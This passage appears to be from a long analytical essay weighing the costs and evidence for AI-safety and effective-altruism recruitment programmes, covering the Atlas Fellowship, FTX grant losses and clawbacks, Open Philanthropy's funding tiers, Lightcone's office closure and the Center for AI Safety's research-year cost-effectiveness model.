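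Thirty per cent of 111 is about 33 people, which works out at roughly $245,000 for each transformed fellow. The high response rate makes the satisfaction scores more credible, but students who have just received $50,000 and a free trip are likely to give generous scores. The technique question is better because it has a baseline, though it relies on memory and the fellows knew which answer their teachers hoped for. Neither measure covers what the fellows did afterwards.

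The Center for AI Safety has modelled the value of Atlas, but nobody appears to have published a list or count of where the fellows went. Atlas's website quotes a fellow from India who helped develop a proposal for an international AI verification agency, for a report to a United Nations body. Another fellow, who later worked for Atlas as a junior counselor, said that most of those he had kept up with were still interested in AI risk, but acknowledged that they were mostly a selected group. He also thought it would take five to ten years before anyone could judge Atlas. Fellows who were 18 in 2022 are now about 22, so a search like BlueDot's of their public profiles could already show what many of them studied and where some of them work.

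Vollmer closed the programme in November 2023. In a letter on the website, he gave three reasons. He had hoped to reach hundreds of students a year, and funders were unlikely to support that. The programme had helped exceptional young people pursue ambitious projects, but less than he had hoped. He and other staff also thought they could do more good by working on AI safety themselves.

Vollmer's second reason carries weight because founders seldom volunteer it. He mentioned a thorough evaluation of the programme's effects, which would be more useful than the letter if Atlas released it. The third reason depends on timing, because a 17-year-old recruit may need five years or more to become a researcher, while the staff could start at once. Atlas was still paying scholarships in 2024.

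### The Global Challenges Project

The Global Challenges Project (GCP) ran shorter events for university students. *Global Challenges Project—Existential Risk Workshop* advertised a free three-day workshop in Berkeley over a Thanksgiving break, with help for travel. Students interested in EA would examine the arguments about extinction risk from AI and biotechnology and meet professionals from both fields. *Apply to attend a Global Challenges Project workshop in 2025* shows that by then the project described its subject as AI safety and biosecurity and planned six workshops in Boston, Oxford and Berkeley.

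In March 2024, Open Philanthropy granted $441,000 for the workshops (*Global Challenges Project General Support 2024*, 2024), and that November it granted another $496,000 (*Global Challenges Project General Support November 2024*, 2024). It had also supported the project in March 2023. A separate grant of $687,589 paid for other work, including a summer programme for EA group leaders and a mentorship scheme, so it should not count towards the cost of the workshops.

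If the November grant covered only the six workshops planned for 2025, each cost about $83,000. With 30 students at each, that would be about $2,800 per student, roughly a tenth of the cost per student of Atlas's summer programme without the scholarship. The figure of 30 is a guess. GCP does not seem to have published attendance, acceptance rates, a cost per head or a follow-up survey.

### Telling the effect from the selection

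Students who give up a holiday weekend to discuss human extinction are already unusual, so the selection effect is probably large. A survey at the end of the weekend can't separate this effect from the effect of the retreat.

A survey by the organizers of one retreat, four months afterwards, gives a little more evidence. Thirty-six people replied, about 54% of the participants. Seven said the retreat had influenced which area they worked on, and seven had started research collaborations with people they met there. The safer figure for each is about 10% of all participants, rather than 19% of respondents. Twenty-six said they had made useful connections, so for most respondents the retreat's main effect was on whom they knew.

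*Insights and Best Practices for CEA Group Support-Funded Retreats* reviewed 15 retreats using feedback surveys, budgets and interviews. The reviewer found that interviews showed the retreats' value more accurately than surveys did. University retreats had a median of 15 attendees. At that size, a retreat that changes one student in ten will often change one person or nobody, so a single event provides almost no evidence of how well retreats work.

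*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked 89 people the same questions before and after a Harvard event about a book on AI extinction risk, which avoided relying on their memory. Their median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe was 70% afterwards. However, they had chosen to attend, and their views at the end of the evening may not last or lead to any action.

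The nearest thing to a controlled test is a study of conferences, not retreats. *Case control survey of EAGx attendees* compared people who attended EAGx, a series of EA conferences, with a comparison group and found no significant effect on behaviour. This is some evidence against large average effects from a weekend of meeting people, although retreats are smaller and more intense. With a sample of only 78, the study would usually miss a large effect on one attendee in 20. CEA's events staff welcomed the result and admitted they had not done a great job of sharing how they measured their programmes.

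GCP could have run a better test with the workshops it planned in Boston for January and October 2025. If it had taken applications for both at once and assigned the dates at random, it could have surveyed everyone in September, when half had attended and half were still waiting. Nobody would have lost a place. If 10% of the first group and 2% of the second had changed their plans, GCP would need about 135 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. At 30 students a workshop, that would take nine workshops, or a year and a half at the 2025 pace. GCP could also have varied the number of professional guests to see whether the guests mattered more than the time together.

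### Persuading the young

The features that make a retreat effective also make it hard for students to resist an idea. They spend days in a small group of people who agree with each other, away from their own friends and family. Dave, the former president of Columbia's EA group, concluded that he had adopted his views on AI in this way. Atlas's participants were younger, stayed longer and received far more money.

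The organizers answered that they chose instructors they trusted to help students clarify and achieve their own values rather than change those values. Atlas taught poverty, climate change and game theory as well as AI risk. Its best safeguard may have been accidental, in that fellows had the scholarship before the summer programme began, as one of them pointed out, and could have ignored the teaching without losing anything.

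The application asked students to analyse an essay on AI risk. The same fellow thought the prize gave them a good reason to understand the argument and build a counterargument. But a finalist who did not win a place thought that applicants had to phrase their answers to match the staff's way of thinking, and that pupils at elite schools were better at this. Even applicants who wrote strong objections could have learned which objections the judges respected.

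Other readers doubted that early persuasion lasts. One suspected that people who join EA young are more likely to leave, and another noted that teenagers change quickly, which makes promising ones hard to pick. If these readers are right, programmes like Atlas do less lasting harm than critics fear but are also a worse investment.

By August 2023 the writer who had posted a call for more retreats had mostly stopped endorsing it. Retreats cost more than the writer had realised, and Dave seemed right about their part in the problems of EA groups. The writer now favoured welcoming places to work and talk on campus, which had helped the Harvard AI Safety Team, and thought any retreat should have a specific audience and purpose, such as introducing people interested in AI policy to those who do it in Washington.

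## The FTX collapse and the programmes that ended

Atlas had received most of its FTX money before the exchange failed, but many other grantees were still waiting for theirs. The FTX Future Fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September 2022 (Kahn 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*), but it does not appear to have divided that total by subject. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues 2022) lists $34 million under "Effective Altruism" and $10 million under "Empowering Exceptional People", out of $132 million awarded by June. The fund had therefore promised community building very roughly $35 million to $45 million by the summer, and probably more by November.

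Kahn lists $13.9 million for CEA. Smaller sums went to outreach projects, such as $1 million for Non-trivial Pursuits, which helps students plan their careers, and $300,000 for a worldwide search for talented young people.

### Unpaid instalments

The fund's staff and MacAskill, who advised it, resigned together in November 2022 and wrote in their resignation statement that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants. According to an unnamed source in Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire*, about $90 million of the promised money would never be paid. That is 56% of the September total, though the share is lower if the fund approved many more grants that autumn. If the unpaid grants were spread across subjects as the June grants were, around $23 million of the loss fell under "Effective Altruism".

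Some evidence about what worked was lost as well. The regranting scheme was a six-month trial with more than $100 million set aside, and the staff planned to review its results systematically in October. They were also developing a standard way to estimate the cost-effectiveness of all their grants. FTX failed a few weeks later, and neither the review nor the method seems to have been published. In the June update, the staff judged the scheme promising, partly because they would have been happy to make about 80% of its grants, by value, on their own judgment. That figure measures agreement between grantmakers, not results, and most of the projects had barely started.

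### Money that had to go back

American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate recover some of the payments the company made before it failed, so that its creditors can share them. These recoveries, called clawbacks, can cover payments from the previous 90 days or, for fraudulent transfers, the previous two years. The two-year period included every grant the Future Fund had made.

Grantees who had been paid therefore did not know whether they could spend the money. 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit working on pandemic preparedness, told Bloomberg News that it had left a $350,000 grant untouched. It had already spent an earlier $25,000 from one of the bankrupt FTX companies. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel wrote in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* that she had received an "onslaught" of questions, most of which she could not answer because Open Philanthropy was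 her only client.

The largest known repayment in this account came from Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that then housed CEA and 80,000 Hours. It announced in *EV updates* that it had paid the estate $26,786,503, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. The estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to a passage quoted in *FTX Examiner Report*. Its lawyers decided that the smallest donations were not worth pursuing, although some people with grants under $50,000 received demand letters. Molly (2025) explained in *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired* that the two-year American deadline for suing passed in November 2024, but grantees in countries with longer limits could still face claims.

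These repayments complicate any estimate of what FTX spent on recruitment. If a group spent an FTX grant on staff and events in 2022 and later repaid it with another donor's money, the programme cost the same but the other donor paid for it. Effective Ventures said some of its settlement came from donors who had agreed to this use. Those donors then had less to give to new projects.

Effective Ventures' income fell 51% to £31.7 million in the year to June 2024, according to UKTN's *Effective Altruism charity sees funding plummet after imprisonment of major donor* (2025). FTX was probably not the only cause, because Effective Ventures had started turning its projects into independent organisations, which would take their income with them.

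### Open Philanthropy's offer to grantees

Open Philanthropy invited grantees affected by the FTX collapse to apply for replacement funding if they worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the longtermist community. The call, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, covered people whose FTX money had never arrived and people who wanted to set aside what they had received. The form was short, and applicants could attach their old proposals.

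Open Philanthropy planned to judge these applications by its usual standard, with some allowance for the value of stability, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. It also declined to insure grantees against clawbacks. One reader explained that insurance could encourage lawsuits. Someone with a broken leg is unlikely to sue a penniless student but will readily sue an insured one, and an estate's lawyers might likewise be more willing to sue a grantee with a rich funder.

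Five months later another reader asked how many grants the programme had made. Nobody answered in the thread, and Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a total elsewhere. Without that total, there is no way to tell how much of the lost $90 million the programme replaced.

### The pause

While FTX was failing, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments. Holden Karnofsky, its co-chief executive, gave the reasons in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022). Open Philanthropy would have to consider many projects that FTX had been funding, and its own assets had shrunk. The longtermist community was also growing, which meant more applicants. Open Philanthropy made exceptions for urgent requests that were very likely to succeed, especially small ones, and kept its existing commitments.

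Some readers thought this was the wrong moment to be stricter. One urged Open Philanthropy to spend considerably more over the following year. Another pointed out that the same people and project ideas were still available but had less funding, so the next dollar should do more good than usual. A third thought it reasonable to let the weakest fifth of FTX's projects close, with perhaps three months' funding to help their staff move on. These positions are fairly close, because if the next dollar does more good than before, a funder should spend more in total and also refuse some grants it would once have made.

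### A ranking and a budget

Karnofsky (2023) announced in late January 2023, in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, that the pause had ended about a month earlier. Each team leader had ranked the team's grants from the previous 18 months, and Karnofsky had merged the lists. The ranking also included some grants by FTX-associated funders. They compared grants by asking which of any two Open Philanthropy would make if it could make only one. A large grant could appear in several places in the ranking, because the first $1 million for a project may do much more than the second.

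Karnofsky then worked out how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its longtermist money had to last 20 to 50 years. If capital earns a real return of r and is spent down over n years, the yearly budget is the starting sum times r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ). He assumed a return of 5%, which gives the last two rows below. The first two rows apply the same formula to shorter periods.

| Years until the money runs out | Share of the starting capital spent each year |
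|---|---|
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 20 | 8% |
| 50 | 5.5% |

Readers asked about the shorter periods because many people in the field expected transformative AI within 20 years. One thought it made no sense to plan 50 years of alignment research if AGI would arrive in 20. Karnofsky replied that money might be most useful just before transformative AI arrives, when it is clearer what to do, and that even a 10% to 25% chance of a longer wait justified saving some of it. He had also reviewed the lower-ranked grants and did not think they were strong enough to justify spending faster. A shorter period would also have weakened the case for recruitment, because students take years to train.

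Karnofsky divided the ranked grants into tiers, with tier 1 the best, and considered what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier. Open Philanthropy would fund tiers 1 to 4, plus tier 5 grants that took little time to investigate and did not imply a long commitment. About 40% of its longtermist spending in the previous 18 months would have qualified as tier 4 or above, and about 70% as tier 5 or above. Karnofsky suggested the midpoint, 55%, as a point estimate.

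He would have preferred to estimate the value per dollar of every grant and of the grants Open Philanthropy might make in future, but none of the several attempts he had seen persuaded him to depart from his less formal judgment. When a reader asked whether the typical borderline grant now had to be two or three times as good as before, he had no good answer. The tiers ranked grants without measuring how much better one was than another, so they do not give a return on community building.

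### What the 55% means

Karnofsky denied that the other 45% had been bad grants. The bar for funding had risen because other funders had less to give and more people were doing work worth funding. Neither change affects what a past grant achieved. A student programme that deserved money in 2021 could lose out in 2023 to a research group that FTX would previously have supported.

For the same reason, he expected total longtermist funding to stay flat or rise. Open Philanthropy could roughly double its spending before it would be on course to run out of money in 20 years. At the 5% annual return he used as an illustration, this implies it was spending about 4% of its longtermist capital a year, less than the capital was expected to earn. Despite the fall in assets, Berger expected Open Philanthropy to recommend over $700 million in grants across all causes in 2023, up from more than $650 million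 in 2022.

The percentages refer to dollars, so they are a poor guide to how many grantees would have been turned away. One reader counted 142 longtermist grants since July 2021, worth about $235 million, of which the ten largest made up $129 million, or 55%. If only those ten had passed, 132 grants would have failed, but if most of the very large grants had failed, fewer than ten refusals could account for the 45% of the money that did not pass. Student organizers and others with small grants could not tell from the announcement how likely they were to lose their funding. A reader who asked for separate figures for individuals and organisations does not seem to have received any, and Karnofsky did not separate recruitment grants from research grants.

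### Whether to publish the tiers

Open Philanthropy kept the ranking private. A reader who worked at Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps start new charities, asked for the full list. The reader thought longtermist funders should openly discuss which projects meet their bar, as GiveWell does when it recommends global health charities. Founders would then learn what Open Philanthropy wanted, and other donors could support projects it had undervalued. The reader had recently criticised another fund for neglecting policy work, and some funders had responded by looking into the area. The reader could make that criticism only because the fund had published its grants and its evaluations of them.

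Another reader expected a published list to sort organisations into first and second class, even though Open Philanthropy had ranked individual grants. Outsiders would see a tier but little of the evidence for it, and grantees would want explanations. The list was also made quickly, mainly to decide where to draw the line. A third reader suggested treating each tier as accurate to within one tier, which would blur the difference between a grant that qualified easily and one that did not qualify.

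Several grantees, including Rethink Priorities, Lightcone and the Atlas Fellowship, volunteered to have their tiers published. The Atlas representative then withdrew the offer, doubting that readers would interpret the number correctly. Another reader joked about opting in on behalf of a future organisation, but only if its tier was good. This is a real problem with a voluntary list, because it would contain mostly good results.

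Telling each grantee its own tier in private would have avoided most of these objections. It would have taken some staff time, but people running borderline programmes would have had early warning to look for other funders. Even the full list would have given outsiders only limited evidence about the recruitment programmes, because it would have shown what well-informed grantmakers believed. In many cases, those beliefs were the only evidence anyone had.

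### The offices Lightcone chose to close

The Future Fund's regranting scheme ended because the money was gone. Some of its grantees' projects presumably ended for the same reason, though nobody appears to have published a list. Vollmer gave limited funding as one of his reasons for closing Atlas. Lightcone Infrastructure decided in January 2023 to close its Berkeley offices mainly because its managers doubted that the offices were doing good.

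*Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) contains the messages that Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace sent to the offices' users. The offices opened in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and for members of the EA and rationalist communities. (Rationalists, many of whom gather on LessWrong, try to improve how people reason.) Habryka estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the offices, including guests and partygoers. More than 100 had near-permanent access.

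Rent for the Lightcone offices was $70,000 a month, food and drink $35,000, and contractors $5,000. With about $75,000 a year for Lightcone's own staff, the total was roughly $1.4 million a year, or at most $14,000 for each regular member. The managers thought they had paid about one and a half times the necessary rent because they wanted to open quickly and be able to leave at short notice. A commenter in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* put the offices' operating costs at $3 million, which may cover more than a year or include costs missing from the monthly figures.

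Lightcone could have kept its offices open. It had bought a Berkeley hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, with a loan of about $16 million from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and had planned to move the offices there. The Future Fund had been one of its main funders in 2022, so losing that money may have influenced the decision to close the offices, but Habryka had listed most of his doubts in October, before FTX failed.

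Pace complained mainly about the format. Running a second site took up too much of his time, and an office was hard to experiment with once people depended on it. Few new projects had come from people who met at the offices. Participants in the research programme MATS had spent two and a half months there, and he thought a four-day workshop would have been a better way to find the few worth investing in further. He also thought newcomers increasingly came for interesting, well-paid jobs. One person he interviewed said they often could not tell whether a newcomer was curious about some research or trying to learn what the community rewarded.

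These problems are reasons to expect a low return, and a cheaper or more selective programme might fix them. But Habryka thought the return could be negative. He had always assumed that the surrounding community was roughly on track to solve the most important problems, so helping it grow was good. If that assumption was wrong, improving the office would increase the harm it did.

Part of his concern was that people worried about AI had helped to build it. They had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he thought that talk of AGI's risks had made many people keener to build it first. Safety researchers had also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and he believed this method had made AI products more profitable and drawn in investment. He suspected that many alignment researchers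 were mainly trying to make the field look respectable, and that FTX's dishonesty was not far from the wider community's normal behaviour.

As a simplified example, suppose a programme recruits 100 people, of whom 90 do useful safety work and ten end up making AI more powerful. The programme is harmful overall if each of the ten does more than nine times as much harm as each of the 90 does good. If 20 of the 100 end up making AI more powerful, the threshold falls to four times. An organizer at Harvard had already worried that a technical pitch attracted such people. But no group has published the proportion of recruits who do this, and estimates of the harm depend on disputed views about whether faster progress is dangerous.

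Habryka admitted that selection might explain some of what he saw. The community attracts intelligent people who are open to strange ideas, and such people might have advanced AI without hearing about its risks. He thought this less likely but did not demonstrate it. A programme is not to blame for alumni who would have joined an AI company anyway.

Habryka's best examples are also weak evidence about the 2021 to 2022 programmes. All three companies existed before the offices opened and most of the new recruitment money arrived. Recruits from those years could have done harm by joining the companies or making them look safer than they were, but could not have caused the companies' founding. Habryka was unsure of his conclusions, and wondered whether he just disliked seeing his social world become more professional.

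Before the closure, Pace interviewed 16 of the offices' users, including the leaders of the three organisations based there, FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured. He learned of benefits he had not known about and became more hopeful about building similar places. Neither manager published a count of what the users had gone on to do, so the case for closing rests on the managers' impressions. They knew the offices and their users well, and closing was a loss for them, but they made their judgement when many people in the community had just lost confidence in its leaders.

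One reader who replied to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* disputed the claim about researchers' motives, arguing that most were simply trying to make progress and that those who were not were usually open about it. Another reader understood that the organisations in the offices had raised money for a new space from the same funders within weeks. If so, the closure did little to slow the community growth that Habryka had wanted to stop supporting.

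Lightcone turned the hotel into Lighthaven, a venue for conferences and programmes. When a reader later asked how this differed from the offices, the reply was that Lighthaven charges most of its users, has about 10 to 20 permanent residents, and hosts people from other communities. Charging shows that visitors value the place and discourages people who come because everything is free. It does not resolve Habryka's original worry, because people will also pay for a place that helps them do harm.

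Nearly two years later, Habryka objected to the end of undergraduate stipends. He based his objection on Open Philanthropy's high opinion of student groups, so it did not mean that his own doubts had gone.

### A natural experiment with too many causes

The fraud at FTX seems to have created a natural experiment, in which an outside event gives some people a treatment and withholds it from others for reasons unrelated to how well they would otherwise have done. The quality of the student programmes FTX funded did not cause its collapse, so a researcher might compare grantees who lost their money with similar grantees who kept it, and attribute the difference in outcomes to the funding.

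Open Philanthropy's offer biases this comparison. Its staff tried to fund the better projects, so those left without money were probably weaker on average. Suppose ten programmes lost their grants and Open Philanthropy funded the best six. The other four would have produced less than those six even if FTX had paid everyone. A comparison that treats all ten programmes as one group avoids this problem, but it measures the effect of losing a grant and possibly getting another, which is likely to be smaller than the effect of losing funding altogether.

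The collapse also affected grantees who had already received their money, as some had to return it or were afraid to spend it. Open Philanthropy's grantees faced a higher bar for funding, and every group connected with EA had to answer for the scandal, whoever had funded it. The overall cut in funding may not have been large, since Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending to hold steady or grow. ChatGPT's release in the same month is another confounder.

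It would be better to make a narrower comparison, between people whose small grants for a student's research or career change the Future Fund approved and paid in October 2022 and people whose similar grants it had approved but not yet paid in November. The fund usually approved regrants within 72 hours, so whether a grant arrived before the bankruptcy depended partly on the week in which someone proposed it, which would make the split between the groups close to random. The evaluator would need to include everyone in the second group, whether or not they found other funding, and could check their careers from public profiles.

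With 30 people in each group, any difference in the share working on AI safety would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, which might be too large to show much. The records needed to build the two lists belonged to a fund whose staff had all resigned.

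## The Center for AI Safety's model of student programmes

In July 2023, eight months after FTX failed, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a method for estimating the cost-effectiveness of programmes that bring people into AI safety research. It had commissioned the method to help choose between such programmes. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers four student programmes and compares them with paying a researcher directly. This appears to be the only published numerical comparison of the two. CAIS called the work a starting point for discussion and warned that it did not necessarily endorse the numbers in full.

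### A research year as the unit

One quality-adjusted research year (QARY) is 2,000 hours of work, or 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning field. The scientist works at peak productivity, does the work now and stays in the AI profession. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. Work that differs from this standard counts for more or less, so a year on a topic that CAIS considers ten times as relevant counts as ten QARYs.

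For each participant, the model adds up these weights over the 60 years after the programme starts:

QARYs = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · q(t) dt

The term s is "scientist-equivalence", the value of an hour of this person's work relative to an hour of a research scientist's, and a is ability relative to the average. Inside the integral, h is the share of a full working year spent on research, r is the relevance of the topic, p is productivity as a share of the person's peak, d is the discount for work done later, and q is the chance that the person is still in AI. The benefit of a programme is the expected total with the programme minus the expected total without it. Dividing this by the programme's cost in millions of dollars gives its cost-effectiveness.

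CAIS gave a scientist a weight of 1, a professor 10, and an engineer or a PhD student 0.1. A PhD student's expected weight rises to about 0.67 after graduation, because some graduates become scientists or professors. The professor's weight strongly affects this figure, since a 5% chance of becoming a professor would alone contribute 0.5.

### Ten students and $200,000

CAIS introduced the method with a hypothetical programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each student graduates in two years and then has a 2% chance of working as a research scientist for the remaining 58 of the 60 years. With the programme they would study adversarial robustness, which has a relevance of 1, and without it they would study something with a relevance of 0. All the other weights are 1.

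Each student is therefore worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and the ten together are worth 11.6. Dividing by $0.2 million gives 58 QARYs per $1 million. (It is a coincidence that this equals the number of years.)

The example leaves out the discount for later work. CAIS values research done a year from now 20% less than research done today, so work done t years from now is worth 0.8ᵗ as much. Applying this discount cuts the result from 58 QARYs per $1 million to about 2.9.

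### The results

The model covers four programmes. The Atlas Fellowship gave high school students a scholarship and a summer programme. ML Safety Scholars was a summer course that CAIS ran for undergraduates. The third programme is a hypothetical student group with a large budget at a top university, based on groups like those at Harvard, MIT and Stanford. The fourth gave stipends to undergraduates whom the ML Safety Student Scholarship had connected with research opportunities.

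CAIS compared these with two hypothetical grants, one paying a research scientist for a year and the other paying a PhD student for five. Both researchers would study trojans, which are hidden flaws that make an AI system misbehave when a particular trigger appears. CAIS gave this topic a relevance of 10.

| | QARYs per $1 million | QARYs gained | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate stipends | 340 | 17 | $50,000 |
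| Scientist, one year | 170 | 84 | $500,000 |
| Student group | 140 | 50 | $350,000 |
| PhD student, five years | 35 | 8.7 | $250,000 |
| ML Safety Scholars | 19 | 6.4 | $330,000 |
| Atlas Fellowship | 4.7 | 43 | $9,000,000 |

On these figures, a student group is slightly worse value than a funded scientist and four times better than a funded PhD student, and the stipends are the best value. But the stipends are by far the smallest programme, so their figure is a poor guide to what a budget of several million dollars would achieve.

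### ML Safety Scholars

ML Safety Scholars is the only one of the four that CAIS described in detail elsewhere. *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* (TW123, Dan H and colleagues, 2022) describes nine weeks of online study for undergraduates, at 30 to 40 hours a week, with a $4,500 stipend, paid for by the FTX Future Fund's regranting scheme. Students needed some mathematics and programming but no machine learning. They worked through university courses on machine learning and deep learning before starting new material on safety by Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS.

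Thomas Woodside, who managed the course, reported that 63 students graduated and 41 dropped out. Many had assumed the stated hours were exaggerated. Eight of those who left had plagiarised, and at least two seemed to have enrolled only for the money. Women were more likely than men to drop out. Woodside regretted not following up sooner with students who fell behind.

All 63 graduates answered an anonymous survey, because they had to complete it to receive their final stipend. Forty-four said the course had made them think AI safety was more important, and one said it had made them think it was less important. The survey left out the dropouts. Ninety per cent of the graduates had already had some contact with EA or AI safety, 66% had read a book on the subject, and 29% had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or something similar.

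Most graduates said they would not have taken the course without the stipend, and five said it was their main reason for taking it. This is stronger evidence for paying people than the surveys of student organizers, probably because a 40-hour week rules out a summer job and running a club usually does not. But the stipends also made the course expensive. If every graduate received the full $4,500, stipends came to $283,500 of the $330,000 in the model.

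Woodside planned to survey students in the spring of 2023 about what they had gone on to do, and called this "the real test of our program." CAIS does not appear to have published the results, and it did not run the course again that year. In *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program*, CAIS had already introduced an eight-week version for students who knew deep learning, which it expected to be more cost-effective. The model estimates 6.4 QARYs for the original course, or about one for every ten graduates.

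### Why the programmes differ

CAIS added the weights in stages. The table gives QARYs per $1 million after each one.

| Weights included | Atlas | ML Safety Scholars | Student group | Stipends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of students only | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| Chance of a research career, and type of job | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| Ability and relevance of topic | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
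| Productivity, leaving AI and time discount | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

In the first row, each student is worth the same as a student in the simple example, so the results differ only because of the cost per person. At 1.16 QARYs per student, the results imply a cost of about $80,000 for an Atlas fellow, $6,000 for a student on ML Safety Scholars, and a little over $2,000 for a group member or stipend holder. Atlas gains more than any other programme from the relevance weight but still ranks last. If it had produced the same benefit at its lower 2023 spending of about $4.5 million, its result would double to nearly 10 but would still be the lowest.

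The stipends take the lead in the second row because CAIS thought students who already had a research placement were much more likely to become researchers. ML Safety Scholars falls behind in the third row because CAIS judged that the course had less effect than the other programmes on what its students would work on. That judgement is consistent with the fact that 90% of the class already knew people or ideas in the field.

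The last row reduces Atlas about 70-fold, the course and the stipends about 50-fold, and the student group only 20-fold. Some of the group's members are PhD students, who start producing research soon, whereas a high school student might take a decade to start.

### How able is the funded scientist?

In CAIS's comparison, the funded scientist has ten times the field's average ability, while the typical undergraduate in the student group has average ability and the typical PhD student has 1.5 times the average. One reader could not see how a single year of work could be worth 84 years. Oliver Z of CAIS confirmed that ten times the ability and ten times the relevance give 100, which the discount and a slight allowance for productivity reduce to 84.

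If the scientist is of average ability, the estimate falls from 170 to about 17 QARYs per $1 million, compared with 140 for the student group. The scientist would need to be about 8.5 times as able as the average to match the student group, and about 20 times as able to match the stipends.

CAIS's figure may be right if funders can pick out exceptional people, and CAIS has a reason to use it, since few funders would choose a scientist at random. But a student group might also attract an exceptional person, and CAIS gave students no such advantage, on the grounds that nobody can reliably identify the best future researchers among undergraduates. The comparison therefore depends on how much better funders are at choosing established scientists than organizers are at choosing students.

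Relevance can also shift the comparison in the opposite direction. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), the Center for AI Safety's companion to its student analysis, assigns a relevance of 100 to power aversion, which concerns AI systems that avoid seeking power. The table shows what a funded scientist would be worth on each topic, with CAIS's other assumptions unchanged.

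| Scientist's ability | Trojans (relevance 10) | Power aversion (relevance 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 17 | 170 |
| 3 times average | 50 | 500 |
| 10 times average | 170 | 1,700 |

An average scientist working on power aversion would be slightly better value than the student group, and an exceptional one would be 12 times better. A student group could also steer its members towards power aversion, which would make it better value too. If CAIS's ratings are right, the choice of topic can matter more than the choice between recruitment and research.

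### Salaries and what happens after the grant

CAIS compares a direct grant that covers a scientist's whole cost for a year with $350,000 for a student group. The $350,000 does not include the salaries that the researchers the group produces will need for decades. The comparison is fair if AI companies or universities pay those salaries with money that would never have gone to safety. Otherwise, the same funders have to pay for both the group and the research.

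By CAIS's weights, $1 million spent on average scientists studying trojans buys 17 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) if spent today, but only 2.8 if spent eight years from now. A funder that expects to pay its recruits' salaries would therefore do better to hire scientists of similar ability now, if it can find them. Zabel thought in 2022 that funders often couldn't find them. CAIS's direct grant, by contrast, depends on finding a scientist of ten times average ability who will change topic for $500,000.

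CAIS also assumed that the scientist stops studying trojans when the grant ends. If one in five such scientists stayed on the topic permanently with other funding, the result would rise from 170 to roughly 300, ignoring any who later left AI. Zabel argued that good research attracts people to a field, which would raise the result further. However, CAIS counted the work of the student group's members for up to 60 years, which favours the student group.

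### How much sooner is better

The 20% discount is much steeper than the 5% annual return that Karnofsky used in Open Philanthropy's planning. CAIS argued that new areas of machine learning often grow exponentially, so an early researcher has more influence than a late one. It reasoned that if work on interpreting neural networks had started a year earlier, the area might now have 20% more researchers. CAIS thought 30% was also plausible, especially if powerful AI will arrive soon.

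The Center for AI Safety gave the example of a student who will finish a PhD in eight years. With its 20% annual discount, one research year today is worth as much as six then. People who think the most useful research has to wait for more advanced AI systems would disagree with this discount. Theirs could be negative, meaning that later work is worth more. If research gained 20% in value each year, a full year now would be worth 0.23 of a year then.

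The student group ranks first among the four programmes at very high discount rates. At very low rates it ties for last, and the stipends rank first. The ranking changes because of the PhD students, who can start useful work sooner than undergraduates. If a PhD student starts in one year and an undergraduate in eight, the PhD student's first year of work is worth 12 times as much as the undergraduate's at a 30% discount rate, nearly five times as much at 20%, and 1.4 times as much at 5%.

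A funder that accepts the 20% discount should spend faster than Open Philanthropy planned to, because money earning 5% a year doesn't grow quickly enough to offset research losing a fifth of its value. Karnofsky's reason for saving, that money might do more good later, is close to the view that CAIS rejected. The two organisations could therefore value the same student group very differently even if they agreed on every fact about it.

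### The $5,200 party

Relevance is the most disputed weight, and the Center for AI Safety acknowledged that a programme's result could differ by a factor of 1,000 between two plausible views of it. In the formula, a 10% chance that a student moves to a topic with a relevance of 100 counts the same as a 1% chance of moving to one with a relevance of 1,000, though neither relevance figure comes from a measurement.

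The companion analysis shows how such estimates can go wrong. The Center for AI Safety's 2022 portfolio included a social event at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which cost about $5,200. The Center estimated the event's benefit at 150 QARYs, or 29,000 per $1 million. The four student programmes together cost $9.7 million and have an estimated benefit of about 116 QARYs.

The party cost about $15 per person, counting everyone who stayed for more than five minutes. Many attendees were professors, whom CAIS weighted ten times as heavily as a scientist. CAIS assumed that attending shifted the average relevance of their later research slightly, by less than a tenth of a unit. Added up over hundreds of people and their whole careers, this shift is worth more in the model than a year of an exceptional scientist's time.

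A shift that small could be real, but no survey could detect it, and if the true shift were zero, the benefit would be zero too. CAIS noted that socials don't scale well and did not conclude that it should stop running more expensive events. It also wrote that asking organizers for their beliefs about topics was "not a robust method" and that future assessments should compare participants' research before and after a programme with a control group's.

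The same problem affects the student programmes less, because students have fewer fixed plans and the assumed changes are larger. CAIS also gave the least useful topics a relevance of 0, so a recruit who ends up making AI more powerful does no harm in the model. Habryka would presumably have given some of that work a negative weight.

### Where the numbers came from

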